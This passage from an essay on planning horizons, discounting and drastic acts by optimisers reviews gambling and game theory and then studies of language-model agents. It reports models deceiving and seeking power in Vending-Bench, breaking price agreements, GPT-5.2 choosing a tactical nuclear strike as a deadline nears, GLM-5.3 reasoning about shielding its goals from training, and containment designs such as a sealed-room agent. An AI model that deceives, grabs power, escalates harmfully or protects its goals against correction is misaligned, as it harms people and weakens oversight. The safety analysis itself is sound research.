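80 > 20γ/(1−γ),

which means a γ below 0.8, or an effective horizon of less than five years.

The company could instead keep its ten-year plan and assign value to the fish left at the end. If each remaining tonne counts for less than a tonne of catch, the best plan still empties the lake. If each counts for more, the best plan is to catch nothing in the last year, even though the lake needs only 80 tonnes to recover. The company therefore has to stop assigning value to fish beyond 80 tonnes, which requires knowing that figure.

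A company that makes a new ten-year plan every year never reaches the tenth year of any plan, so it catches 20 tonnes a year indefinitely. Even a two-year plan is long enough to protect the lake if the company renews it every year. The lake is in danger only when the end date is fixed. Episodic training also has a fixed end date, and a later section covers it as a safeguard.

### The horizon effect in chess

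Like the agent that never collects Hutter's one-time prize, a chess program can fail because it doesn't look far enough ahead. It searches a limited number of moves deep, then scores the position it reaches, for instance by counting pieces. In 1973 Hans Berliner named the resulting errors the horizon effect.

Suppose a chess program looks ahead one move and one reply, and its bishop, worth three points, is trapped. After any quiet move, the opponent takes the bishop. But if the program offers a pawn in a way that forces the opponent to take it, the search ends with a loss of only one point. The program gives up the pawn, faces the same choice on the next move, and gives up another. After three pawns, it has lost as much as the bishop was worth, and the bishop is still trapped.

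Programmers reduce this problem with quiescence search, which looks further ahead in positions where the next move could change the score sharply. This detects a pending capture, but it can miss a slow loss if the position still looks quiet when the search stops. Searching deeper helps the chess program because its objective, winning the game, is already right. A deeper search wouldn't save the fish, because the company's plan gives them no value after the tenth year.

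### The last round

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 language models play the game for ten rounds, and the players knew when it would end. In each round, each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 5 and the other got 0.

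Nobody can punish a defection in round ten, the last round, so a player who wants only points should defect then. But if both players will defect in round ten whatever happens, neither has a reason to cooperate in round nine, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. Two players who reason this way get 10 points each instead of the 30 they would get by cooperating throughout.

The problem can disappear if the players don't know which round will be the last. Suppose each player would respond to a single defection by defecting for ever. A player who defects then gains 2 points once and loses 2 in every later round, so cooperating is better if the chance of another round is always above 50%.

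In experiments with people, cooperation often collapses near the end of a game of known length, which *SODE* (2026) calls the "unraveling effect". Affonso puts human cooperation in the final round at 10 to 20%. The language models varied much more. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in round ten, while GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round. Affonso can't tell whether Claude treats cooperation as a goal in itself or just doesn't apply the backward argument. In a repeated market game in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), an agent defected slightly in round nine and chose exactly its most profitable response in the last round.

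*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports a fifteen-round prisoner's dilemma in which models saw the current round number but not the total number of rounds. Cooperation stayed at about 89 to 95% to the end. This result is what the theory predicts, but it isn't a controlled test of hiding the end date because the experiments also differ in other ways.

### Bold play

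A fixed target can also make extreme risks worthwhile. Suppose a gambler has 100, needs 200, and has no use for any smaller sum. At roulette, a bet on red pays even money and wins 18 times in 38. A single bet of 100 succeeds 47% of the time. If the gambler instead bets 1 at a time until reaching 200 or going broke, the chance of success is

1/(1 + (20/18)¹⁰⁰),

or about 0.003%.

Caution fails here because every bet is unfavourable. Random Services' *Red and Black* explains that each bet lowers the gambler's expected fortune in proportion to the stake. In this case, the loss is about 5% of the stake. The cautious gambler stakes an average total of about 1,900 before the game ends, while the bold one stakes only 100.

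Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved in the 1960s that when the odds are unfavourable, no strategy gives a gambler a better chance of reaching a target than "bold play". The gambler stakes everything each time, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. When the odds are favourable, the smallest possible bets are best, a result that *Two-person red-and-black with bet-dependent win probabilities* credits to Ross. If red won 20 times in 38, bets of 1 would succeed 99.997% of the time and a single large bet only 53%. But small bets take time, and with one round left, a gambler who needs to double their money must stake all of it, whatever the odds.

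A maximum stake limits the loss on each bet but leaves the gambler with the same incentive. *Subfair red-and-black with a limit* shows that bold play isn't always optimal under a limit, but is optimal when the target is a whole multiple of the limit. With a maximum of 10, the gambler should therefore bet 10 every time, which gives a 26% chance of success.

### Deadlines in simulated nuclear crises

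A player who is losing as a deadline approaches is in much the same position as this gambler. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. Every turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options described in words, which Payne scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war, with the first tactical nuclear strike at 450. The side that escalated further generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright.

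Nine games had no deadline apart from a maximum of 40 turns. In the other twelve, the models were told that the game would end after 12 to 20 turns and that whoever held more territory would win.

| Model | Mean action, no deadline | Mean action, deadline | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
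| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

The wins exclude games that a model played against itself. Only GPT-5.2 escalated much more in the deadline games. The median of its highest action per game rose from 175 to 900, and the share of games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons rose from 17% to 100%. In a contest over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was behind on the final turn. It gave "there is no future turn to recover" as a reason for escalating, chose a tactical nuclear strike and won.

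GPT-5.2 also reached full nuclear war twice, but didn't choose it either time. The simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one to represent accidents, which raised GPT-5.2's choices of 725 and 950 to 1,000. Gemini did choose full nuclear war in one deadline game, but on turn 4 of a possible 15.

The games with and without deadlines used different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the deadline's effect from the story's. Two of the four deadline scenarios told the models that defeat would mean annihilation or the overthrow of their government, which could explain some of the escalation. The mineral contest involved no such threat, yet GPT-5.2's highest actions there were still between 450 and 725. Payne also mentions that GPT-5.2 de-escalated in earlier rounds of the scenario about a feared first strike, when no deadline was enforced. The results are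 good evidence that one model escalated when a deadline was combined with a winner-takes-all prize. Researchers would have to run the same scenarios with and without a deadline, many more than 21 times, to isolate its effect.

### Bets that compound

A gambler who maximises expected wealth can go to extremes even with a favourable bet and plenty of time. Suppose an even-money bet wins 60% of the time, and the gambler stakes a share f of their wealth in each round. Expected wealth grows by a factor of 1 + 0.2f per round, so it is highest when the gambler stakes everything. After 20 rounds of doing so, expected wealth is 1.2²⁰, or about 38 times the starting amount. But a single loss leaves the gambler with nothing, and the chance of winning all 20 bets is 0.6²⁰, or about 0.004%. The entire average comes from that one case, where the gambler ends up with about a million times the starting amount.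 More rounds raise the average but lower the chance of having anything left, so this is a form of fanaticism.

In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, proposed maximising the expected logarithm of wealth instead. For this bet, that means choosing f to maximise

0.6 ln(1+f) + 0.4 ln(1−f).

The two terms balance when 0.6/(1+f) = 0.4/(1−f), which gives f = 0.2. A gambler who stakes 20% each time and wins the typical 12 rounds out of 20 ends with about 1.5 times the starting amount. Staking 40% gives higher expected wealth, but with 12 wins the gambler ends slightly poorer than at the start.

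Kelly's rule limits the stake because a loss leaves less money for later bets. If a gambler could stake the same sum in every round regardless of earlier results, losses would add up instead of compounding, and this reason for restraint would disappear.

### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson accepted Kelly's mathematics but denied that everyone with a long horizon should follow the rule. In *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (2011, first published in 1979), he concedes that over enough rounds the Kelly bettor will almost certainly end up richer than someone who bets differently. But the Kelly bettor may still not have the highest expected utility, because the rare cases in which the other bettor ends up richer may matter a great deal.

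The next table shows the best stake for different values of η, the elasticity of marginal utility. Utility is wealth when η = 0, the square root of wealth when η = 0.5, the logarithm of wealth when η = 1, and −1/wealth when η = 2. Wealth is expressed as a multiple of the starting amount.

| η | Best stake | Mean wealth after 20 rounds | Wealth after 12 wins in 20 | Share of wins at which Kelly's rule gives this stake |
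|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 38 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 4.4 | 1.02 | 69% |
| 1 | 20% | 2.2 | 1.50 | 60% |
| 2 | 10% | 1.5 | 1.35 | 55% |

These stakes are the same whether 20 or 20 million rounds remain, so a longer horizon gives no bettor in the table a reason to move towards Kelly's 20%.

Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, defends the Kelly rule but agrees that it maximises expected utility only for people with logarithmic utility, and that it can lead to heavy losses over any finite period. In a simulation of 700 bets, each with an average profit of 14% of the stake, the median run turned 1,000 into 17,269, but the worst of 1,000 runs ended with 18. Staking half as much cut the median to 8,043 but raised the worst result to 145 and the chance of finishing ahead from 87% to 95%. Ziemba recommends such reduced stakes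 for people who want more security.

Harry Markowitz offered a narrower defence, which Ziemba quotes. With probability 1, the Kelly investor will eventually be permanently ahead of someone who keeps to a portfolio with lower expected log growth. Markowitz thinks this shows that Kelly's portfolio does better in the long run, but not that a person with a finite life should choose it.

*The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* offers another defence, arguing that the logarithm is not a matter of taste because it measures how fast one person's wealth grows over time, whereas expected wealth is an average over many parallel outcomes. That average can be the right guide for a group. If a million people staked everything on independent bets and shared the proceeds equally after each round, they would each gain about 20% per round. In an experiment reported in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals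 time optimal decision making in humans*, people's choices came close to maximising the logarithm of wealth when gains compounded, and wealth itself when gains added up. This shows that people adjust to compounding, but it doesn't answer Samuelson, because someone can understand growth rates and still care more about rare outcomes.

Other criteria for long-run growth lead to different choices again. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* uses average log growth divided by its standard deviation, and under this criterion the best choice for the same 60% bet is not to bet at all.

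Eden, Samuelson and Steiner (2026) show in *The Importance of Unlikely Events* that, over a very long horizon, the best investment for utility functions like those in the table is always the Kelly investment for some distorted set of odds. The last column gives these odds for the 60% bet. An investor with η = 0.5 bets as though 69% of rounds will be wins, although the chance of winning that many out of 1,000 is about two in a billion. With η above 1, unusually bad luck determines the choice instead. The typical outcome determines the choice only when utility is logarithmic. Eden and colleagues add that very unlikely histories can also determine the best choice when utility is bounded, so an upper limit on utility doesn't guarantee that an optimiser will plan for the future it is likely to get.

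## What AI agents do over long runs

All the results so far start from a stated objective. An agent built on a language model receives instructions in words instead, and nobody can look up its discount factor. If it does something extreme late in a long run, there are at least three possible reasons. Its objective may give great weight to the far future, as in the break-even rule. It may lose track of its task as the steps add up. Or it may copy its own earlier moves, because a language model learns by predicting how a text continues, and its input is by then mostly a record of what it has already done.

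These explanations lead to different predictions. A far-sighted agent should respond to how much time is left, so it should stop making large investments once it learns that the run will soon end. An agent that copies its own earlier actions should respond to what its record contains, however much time is left. An agent that loses track should make more mistakes of every kind, without tending towards too much of one thing.

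### BioBlue

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2026) tested whether language models turn into runaway optimisers when they manage something simple for a long time. It used two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in four environments, with ten runs of 100 steps per model. At every step the model received the full history of its observations, actions and rewards, and output one or two whole numbers. It received a separate score for each goal but no combined total.

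One environment is a potato field that holds at most 20 potatoes and regrows faster the more the model leaves in the ground. A full field can supply 5 potatoes per step indefinitely. In one run, GPT-4o mini sensibly let the field fill up, but then took 2, 3 and 4 potatoes in rotation, an average of two fewer per step than the field could supply. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too many, which slowed the regrowth.

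In two other environments, the model has to keep a bodily level near a target while random changes push it up and down. Eating raises the level and earns 1 point per unit. If the level is more than 10 units from the target, the model loses 10 points for every unit of the difference. Both models mostly managed a single level well, but with two independent levels, both sometimes drove one far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels under control for 41 steps before it began to eat too much of one resource. In another, it began raising its intake of one resource by 5 almost every time it ate (15, 20, 25 and so on, up to 325), and the level finished almost 11,000 above its target of 100.

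The last environment has two stockpiles, and the model can add up to 10 units per step. Each added unit earns less as its stockpile grows, and the model loses points when the stockpiles are unequal. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku's stockpiles were almost equal after seven steps, at 149 and 151. From step 11 it put all 10 units into the first stockpile every time, and it finished with 1,076 and 154. Its harvests earned about 254 points in total, compared with 337 for an even split. It also lost 460 points for the imbalance on the last step alone. Pihlakas and Kuriakose then added a sentence to the instructions explaining that balancing the stockpiles earns more points. Performance improved, but GPT-4o mini still went from an even split to putting everything into one stockpile within six steps, and continued doing so until the end.

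Pihlakas and Kuriakose found these patterns by reading the logs, and they published selected runs rather than failure rates. Some runs went well from start to finish. The study therefore shows that agents can fail in these ways after starting competently, but not how often they do.

### Would a patient agent do this?

A long horizon can't explain the overeating. Once the level is too high, another unit of food earns 1 point once and loses 10 points at every step until the level comes back down. This payoff pattern is the reverse of that for the drastic acts in earlier sections. Even if the penalty began only a step after the meal, overeating would increase total discounted reward only for an agent with γ below about 0.1. In a single step near the end of the worst run, GPT-4o mini earned 325 points for eating and lost about 110,000 to the penalty.

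An agent should balance the stockpiles whether it maximises only the current step's reward or has γ = 0.999, because the next unit always earns more in the smaller stockpile. The potato field is the only environment where a patient agent should act differently from an impatient one. Haiku harvested too much there, which looks short-sighted. GPT-4o mini harvested too little, and no discount factor explains why it left potatoes that would have grown back by the next step.

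BioBlue also couldn't have detected an effect of horizon length, because every run had the same length and the instructions didn't state that length. An agent that knew step 100 was the last would have emptied the field at that step, like the fishing company with its ten-year plan.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations, including imitation of recent actions, a default towards maximising, a habit of adding up scores linearly, and a gradual shift in the model's internal state. They don't claim to know which is right. Adding scores linearly might lead a model to neglect one stockpile, but it wouldn't justify overeating, because the penalty is much larger than the gain. The logs fit imitation better. In the stockpile run, GPT-4o mini's numbers went 5 and 5, 4 and 6, 3 and 7, 2 and 8, 1 and 9, 0 and 10. A system that continues patterns would produce this sequence, and would stop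 at 0 and 10 only because it can't go below zero.

To test this explanation properly, researchers have to change the record and see whether the behaviour changes too. BioBlue didn't do that, but other experiments have, some with much stronger models.

### Copying the record

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words, each with a number. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. This requires no planning, and nearly all the models got the first turn right. They then edited the record of the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong. The more errors the record contained, the worse the model did at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after a long error-free record, but they too got worse when it contained mistakes.

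The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Removing old turns from the record also helped models that didn't reason. Asking them to check their own work didn't fully solve the problem.

In this task a copied mistake only produces a wrong sum, but Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied whether an agent can lose its goal in a similar way, which they call goal drift. They put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund, with instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it held. The agent received news stories and emails that encouraged it to pursue the other goal but never ordered it to switch. The drift score measures how much less of its budget the agent invested in line with its instructions under this pressure than without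 it.

With plain instructions, the agents drifted less under pressure towards profit (scores of 0.25 to 0.37) than under pressure towards lower emissions (0.51 to 0.93). This counts against a general pull towards maximising money in language models, but it doesn't show a preference for low emissions, because the messages in the two versions may not have been equally persuasive. Explicitly telling the agent to ignore everything except its own goal reduced drift in all four models.

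In another version, the agent first had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then go back to cutting emissions. This tests whether a means becomes an end, as when an agent gathers resources for a task and keeps gathering them after the task is done. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted after 64. The agents were generally worse at selling the old investments than at choosing new ones.

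To separate the length of the record from its content, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with a single filler message of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with nonsense, drift rose with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that agents follow the pattern in the record, but most of the correlations weren't statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

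In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the investment simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These showed practically no drift under 30 steps of pressure. When the newer models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had already drifted, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the assigned goal, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, both without extended reasoning, mostly continued in the wrong direction. When the record they took over included 32 steps on a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 reliably recovered within ten steps. Several others put new money into the right companies but kept the old holdings, even though their instructions covered the whole budget.

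These experiments are the closest to a repeat of BioBlue with stronger models, and they suggest its results are partly out of date. A capable agent with a clean record is much less likely to slide into an extreme policy by repeating its own earlier actions. But agents often take over work from other agents, and some may continue a drastic policy that they wouldn't have started. An agent can do this without a far-sighted objective, so shortening its horizon wouldn't stop it.

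### Losing track

In Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. In the original version, every model failed badly in some runs. The Decoder reports that, according to the researchers, the agent typically believed a delivery had arrived when it hadn't, then got stuck in a loop or gave up. This happened regardless of the size of the model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once.

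These breakdowns look nothing like a sacrifice for the future. The agent stops earning and gets nothing in return, either now or later.

The successor, *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts one simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. It takes about 2,000 turns, compared with about 75 for typical programming tests, according to slides from an AI Engineer conference (2026). The score is the money the agent holds at the end of the year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000, and says even the best models earn only a small fraction of this. In a version where models compete with one another, Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, at $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Models also trailed humans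 in *MerchantBench*, a year-long simulation of an online shop, where the best combination of model and software reached 27.3% of the human participants' average net assets.

In that test, the results of an order arrive late, so the agent has to revisit earlier decisions. We therefore can't tell from profit alone whether a low-scoring agent cares too little about later days or cares about them but manages them badly.

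In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied how agents perform as tasks get longer. Their benchmark, HORIZON, uses tasks in web browsing, operating systems, databases and robotics, and lengthens them by adding necessary steps or combining several tasks. They collected more than 3,100 attempts by GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models. Success rates held up fairly well at first, then dropped sharply at a length that differed between areas. Bad planning and forgotten instructions accounted for many of the failures. In some cases the agent ignored an instruction that was still in its context.

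The HORIZON benchmark sorts failures into seven types, such as planning errors, false assumptions and memory limits. None of them covers an agent that understands its task and pursues one goal too far. Runs like those in BioBlue would be counted under one of these types, so HORIZON doesn't show how common they are.

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran 23,392 episodes with ten open models on 396 tasks. The average success rate fell from 76% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 52% on tasks that take two hours or more. The kind of work mattered as much as its length. With credit for partly finished tasks, the programming score fell from 0.90 to 0.44, while the document processing score barely changed. Giving agents a notepad for their observations didn't help any of the ten models on long tasks, and it made six of them worse.

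On the longest tasks, Khanal and colleagues observed what they call meltdowns in 19% of runs by DeepSeek V3 and 13% of runs by MiniMax M2.5, two of the strongest models, and in at most 4% of runs by any other model. They attribute this to strong models trying ambitious, complicated strategies that sometimes get out of control.

The way these meltdowns are measured doesn't support reading them as the runaway behaviour that long-horizon arguments predict. Khanal and colleagues count a meltdown when the agent's last five actions spread over its tools more widely than a set threshold, and more widely than before. Crossing the threshold takes at least four different tools in five actions. A programmer's ordinary routine of listing files, reading one, editing it and running a test already uses four, while an agent that repeats one action forever gets the lowest possible value. The measure would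 therefore miss the repetitive escalation in BioBlue and may count some normal work as a meltdown. Kimi K2.5 also weakens the link between meltdowns and model strength, since it was about as successful as DeepSeek V3 on the longest tasks but melted down in only 4% of runs.

Part of the fall in reliability may come from an agent's harness, the software that runs its tools, stores its notes and restarts it after errors, rather than from the model. Chen and colleagues report that the same model can finish longer tasks in a better harness.

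### Reliability and the reach of a plan

Loss of coherence also matters for the main argument because an unreliable agent has less reason to plan far ahead. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing t steps is pᵗ. Sinha and colleagues use this simplified model to show how small gains in accuracy per step let an agent complete much longer tasks. An agent has about an even chance of completing 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, and 693 steps at 99.9%.

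These numbers match those for γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.999 in the first section's table, because p enters the sum exactly as a chance of survival does. A reward that depends on the agent's own faultless work should be multiplied by p for each step, on top of any other discount. As agents become more reliable, this discount shrinks and demanding long-term projects become worth more to them, even if their goals stay the same. The discount doesn't apply to a permanent change that needs no upkeep, so an agent that expects to make mistakes later may prefer one irreversible act now to a long series of small steps.

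Reliability is improving quickly. METR reported in November 2026 that public models' 50% time horizons had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on its new tasks. The time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, roughly a tenfold increase per year. Longer time horizons don't mean models give more weight to the distant future, but failures like those in Vending-Bench will protect us less and less from an agent that does.

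### Evidence about time preferences

The most direct way to find out how a model weighs the future is to offer it choices between earlier and later rewards. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked language models to choose between a sum of money now and another sum up to five years later. GPT-4o's choices closely followed a hyperbolic curve, which psychologists also use to describe human impatience. Under such a curve, a reward t months away has the weight

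1/(1 + kt),

where a larger k means more impatience.

Hyperbolic weights fall quickly at first and then very slowly, so their sum grows without limit, unlike the sum of weights with a constant γ. Suppose k is 0.1, which halves the weight of a reward ten months away. A gain of 1 per month is then worth a one-time loss of about 19 if it lasts five years, 41 if it lasts fifty years and 64 if it lasts five hundred. A permanent gain is worth any finite loss, so an agent can look impatient in every choice about the next few years and still sacrifice any finite amount for it.

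The evidence doesn't establish that GPT-4o would do so. Its choices over periods of up to five years are weak evidence of how much weight it gives to outcomes a century ahead, and the value of the permanent gain depends entirely on that weight. People also prefer money sooner because they can invest it or because a promised payment may never arrive, and a model trained on human writing may reproduce their answers. A model's questionnaire answers also may not match what it does as an agent.

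Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception and related risks, reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026) that the model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions in training would affect future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

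Imitation and confusion don't explain this reasoning well, because it concerns effects that come after the current task ends. An agent whose objective stopped at the end of the episode would have no use for it. We can't tell from this finding how much the model would give up for such an effect, because it gave up nothing by reasoning about later models, and the break-even rule concerns an agent that accepts a loss. The model may also have been following what it thought its developers wanted, with no lasting goal of its own.

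Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes deceptive and power-seeking behaviour by Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview in the company's business simulation. Opus 4.8 behaved better, but Claude Fable 5 partly returned to the earlier models' behaviour. In the competitive version, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it.

This misconduct is too purposeful to be a loss of coherence. The score here is money, so the misconduct fits the earlier point that an optimiser ignores any harm its score leaves out. But neither lying nor undercutting requires a long horizon. A lie can make money within a day, and a seller that undercuts its partners takes a quick profit at the risk of a price war. We also can't use the power-seeking theorems to explain why a particular agent acted as it did.

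### Isolating the horizon

An experiment could separate the three explanations by offering an agent the drastic act directly. Suppose the agent manages a simulation of the plant from the first section, where a refit adds 1 to daily earnings from tomorrow until the run ends. The experimenters vary only the price of the refit and the number of days that the instructions say remain after today. For each number of days, they find the highest price the agent will pay. An agent that maximises total earnings should pay up to 1 for each remaining day.

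Other versions of the sentence give either a constant daily chance that the plant closes for good or a discount factor. A 1% daily chance of closure and a discount factor of 0.99 should both lead to a highest price of 99. An agent that responds to the number of days but not to the discount factor may understand deadlines without applying discounting in general.

The offer should come on the first day, when the agent has no record to copy and has had no time to lose track. To measure imitation, the experimenters would repeat the offer on day 80 with the same number of days remaining, using one record in which the agent bought several expensive refits and another in which it turned them all down. A far-sighted agent should pay the same price in both cases. If the price follows the record, the agent is imitating its past choices, and if the price varies erratically between identical runs, the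 agent is probably losing track.

Following a stated horizon shows only that an agent can apply an instruction. To learn what it does by default, the experimenters would leave out the sentence stating the horizon and make clear that the refit is permanent. Adding one to the highest price the agent pays then gives its implied effective horizon in days. They should also ask a fresh copy of the model to calculate the break-even price, so that they don't mistake bad arithmetic for a time preference.

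In the most important version of this test, some of the harm would fall on people whose welfare isn't counted in the score. For example, the refit might save money by cutting off a village's water for a week. If the agent refuses at every horizon, something other than the sum is restraining it. If it refuses with 10 days remaining but accepts with 1,000, the longer horizon is making it more willing to cause harm.

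Existing studies cover only parts of this design. Payne compared simulated nuclear crises with and without a deadline, but their stories also differed. Arike and colleagues and Menon and colleagues varied how long an agent had already pursued a temporary goal, not how long it had left. Mazeika and colleagues varied the delay before a single payment but did not include a lasting gain. Experiments with myopic training, covered in the next section, change the objective during training instead of telling a trained model its horizon.

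The full design would be cheap to run. Khanal and colleagues paid about half a cent per episode, so 10,000 episodes at that rate would cost about $50.

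## Safeguards that shorten the horizon

A permanent gain of b per step is worth a one-time loss of up to bγ/(1−γ), so the most direct way to stop an agent from accepting drastic losses is to make it count less future reward. Engineers can lower γ, stop counting reward at a fixed date, or train each action only on its immediate reward. To judge such a safeguard, we need to know whether it lowers the largest loss the agent would accept, how much useful work it prevents, and whether the agent's horizon stays short after training.

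### A lower discount factor

A lower γ reduces the break-even cost, but how low it has to be depends on the act. Solving the break-even rule for γ shows that an agent refuses when

γ < C/(C + b).

If an act loses 1,000 in reward at first and then gains 1 per step, any discount factor γ below about 0.999 is low enough to deter the agent. If a more capable agent finds a way to get the same gain while losing only 10, γ has to be below about 0.91. The initial loss, C, includes only what the reward measures, so almost no discount factor deters an agent from an act that harms people but loses it almost no reward.

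A lower γ also rules out good investments. At γ = 0.99, an agent turns down even a harmless refit that costs 150 and adds 1 per step.

Discounting works better against errors in the agent's model of the world. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) separates the discount factor used to measure an agent's performance from the one the agent plans with. The two should be equal if the agent knows exactly how its environment works. But an agent that has to estimate this from limited data can do better, even as measured with the higher γ, by planning with a lower one.

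Suppose an act immediately reduces reward by 50 and achieves nothing, but the agent has to estimate the gain per step from noisy data, with a standard error of 0.3. At γ = 0.999, the agent takes the act whenever its estimate exceeds 0.05, which happens 43% of the time. At γ = 0.99, the estimate has to exceed 0.505, which happens only 5% of the time. The agent with γ = 0.999 would need a hundred times as much data to make this mistake as rarely.

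Jiang and colleagues explain the effect as overfitting. They fix the rewards and count the policies that could be optimal in some environment with those rewards. At γ = 0 there is only one, which always takes the highest immediate reward (assuming no ties). The set never shrinks as γ rises. With ten states and two actions, it eventually includes at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. Having more candidates makes it more likely that one looks best only because of noise in the data.

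They also prove an upper limit on the resulting loss. This limit has two parts. The first is the largest possible reward times the difference between the two effective horizons, so it shrinks as the planning γ rises. The second comes from errors in the model, and it grows at least with the square of the planning horizon and falls with the square root of the number of observations. In simulations with randomly generated environments, the best planning γ could be lower than the true one of 0.99, and it tended to rise as the agent got more data.

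This protection therefore weakens as the agent learns. It also guards only against errors in the agent's model of the world. If that model is accurate but the reward leaves out some harm, then by the same analysis the agent should plan with the full horizon.

Nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ to 1, meaning they don't discount, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). Totals still stay finite because every response ends. The model often gets a single reward at the end, for instance for a correct answer, and a lower γ would shrink this reward more for longer responses. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* reports that discounting the reward for correctness made answers to maths problems much shorter without making them less accurate, although accuracy begins to fall once answers get too short.

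Discounting is a bigger problem for long tasks. *ProCredit* (2026) describes it as a "length tax" on agents, because even a turn that changes nothing delays every later reward. At γ = 0.95, the first turn gets credit for only 0.6% of the value of a success 100 turns away. This γ affects only how training weighs the steps within one task. It doesn't determine whether the trained model gives weight to what happens after the task ends.

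### Discounting that changes its mind

The hyperbolic weights in the previous section are one alternative a designer might prefer, but they put no limit on how much an agent will give up for a permanent gain. They also make the agent disagree with its earlier plans.

Suppose an agent weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1+t), and at step 10 it can give up a reward of 3 to receive 5 at step 12. At step 0, the agent values the loss at 3/11, or 0.27, and the gain at 5/13, or 0.38, so it plans to make the trade. At step 10, it values the loss at 3 and the gain at only 5/3, so it refuses.

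In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz showed that if the weight on a reward depends only on its delay, an agent is sure to keep to its plans only if the weights are exponential, as they are with a constant γ. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011), by Tor Lattimore and Hutter, extended the analysis to weights that also depend on the agent's age. Plans stay consistent if, at each age, the weights on the remaining dates are the original ones multiplied by a constant. A fixed end date meets this condition because all remaining steps keep equal weight, but a window that always covers the next ten steps doesn't, because each step gives weight to a date that previously had none.

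The refusal at step 10, where the agent keeps putting off its sacrifice, is not a reliable safeguard, because an agent that foresees the refusal has a reason to prevent it. At step 0, it would accept a loss of up to 0.11 to get a device that forces it to carry out the plan. Strotz discussed this kind of commitment and the alternative of choosing only plans that one's later self will follow. For safety, an agent that wants to make its present plans impossible to change is worse than one that is consistently impatient.

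### Episodes in a sealed room

If reward stops counting after step T, a permanent gain that starts at the next step is worth at most b times the number of steps left. The cutoff can itself cause extreme behaviour, as with the company that empties its lake in the last year of its plan. Even in a short episode, an agent might act on the wider world to raise its reward before the episode ends, for example by hacking the computer that records its score.

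Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Hutter designed an agent to avoid this in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020). A human operator sits in a sealed room with the computer, asks the agent for help with a task, and enters rewards. Opening the door ends the episode. Anything the agent causes outside the room can affect only the rewards entered after the door opens, which don't count for that episode, so the agent would not give up any reward to change the outside world.

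The operator can carry useful ideas out of the room, but the agent can't browse the web, run a business or control a robot, and one person has to judge its work before the door opens. These limits rule out most of the work companies want agents to do.

The agent must also learn the right account of where its reward comes from. It could conclude that reward depends on what the operator types during the episode, or on some event in the world afterwards, and both accounts may fit its experience equally well. Cohen and colleagues make the agent favour models that need less memory, and assume that modelling the outside world takes more memory. From this they prove that the agent probably ends up with a harmless model. The proof applies to the long-run behaviour of an idealised agent that nobody could build on a real computer.

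### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

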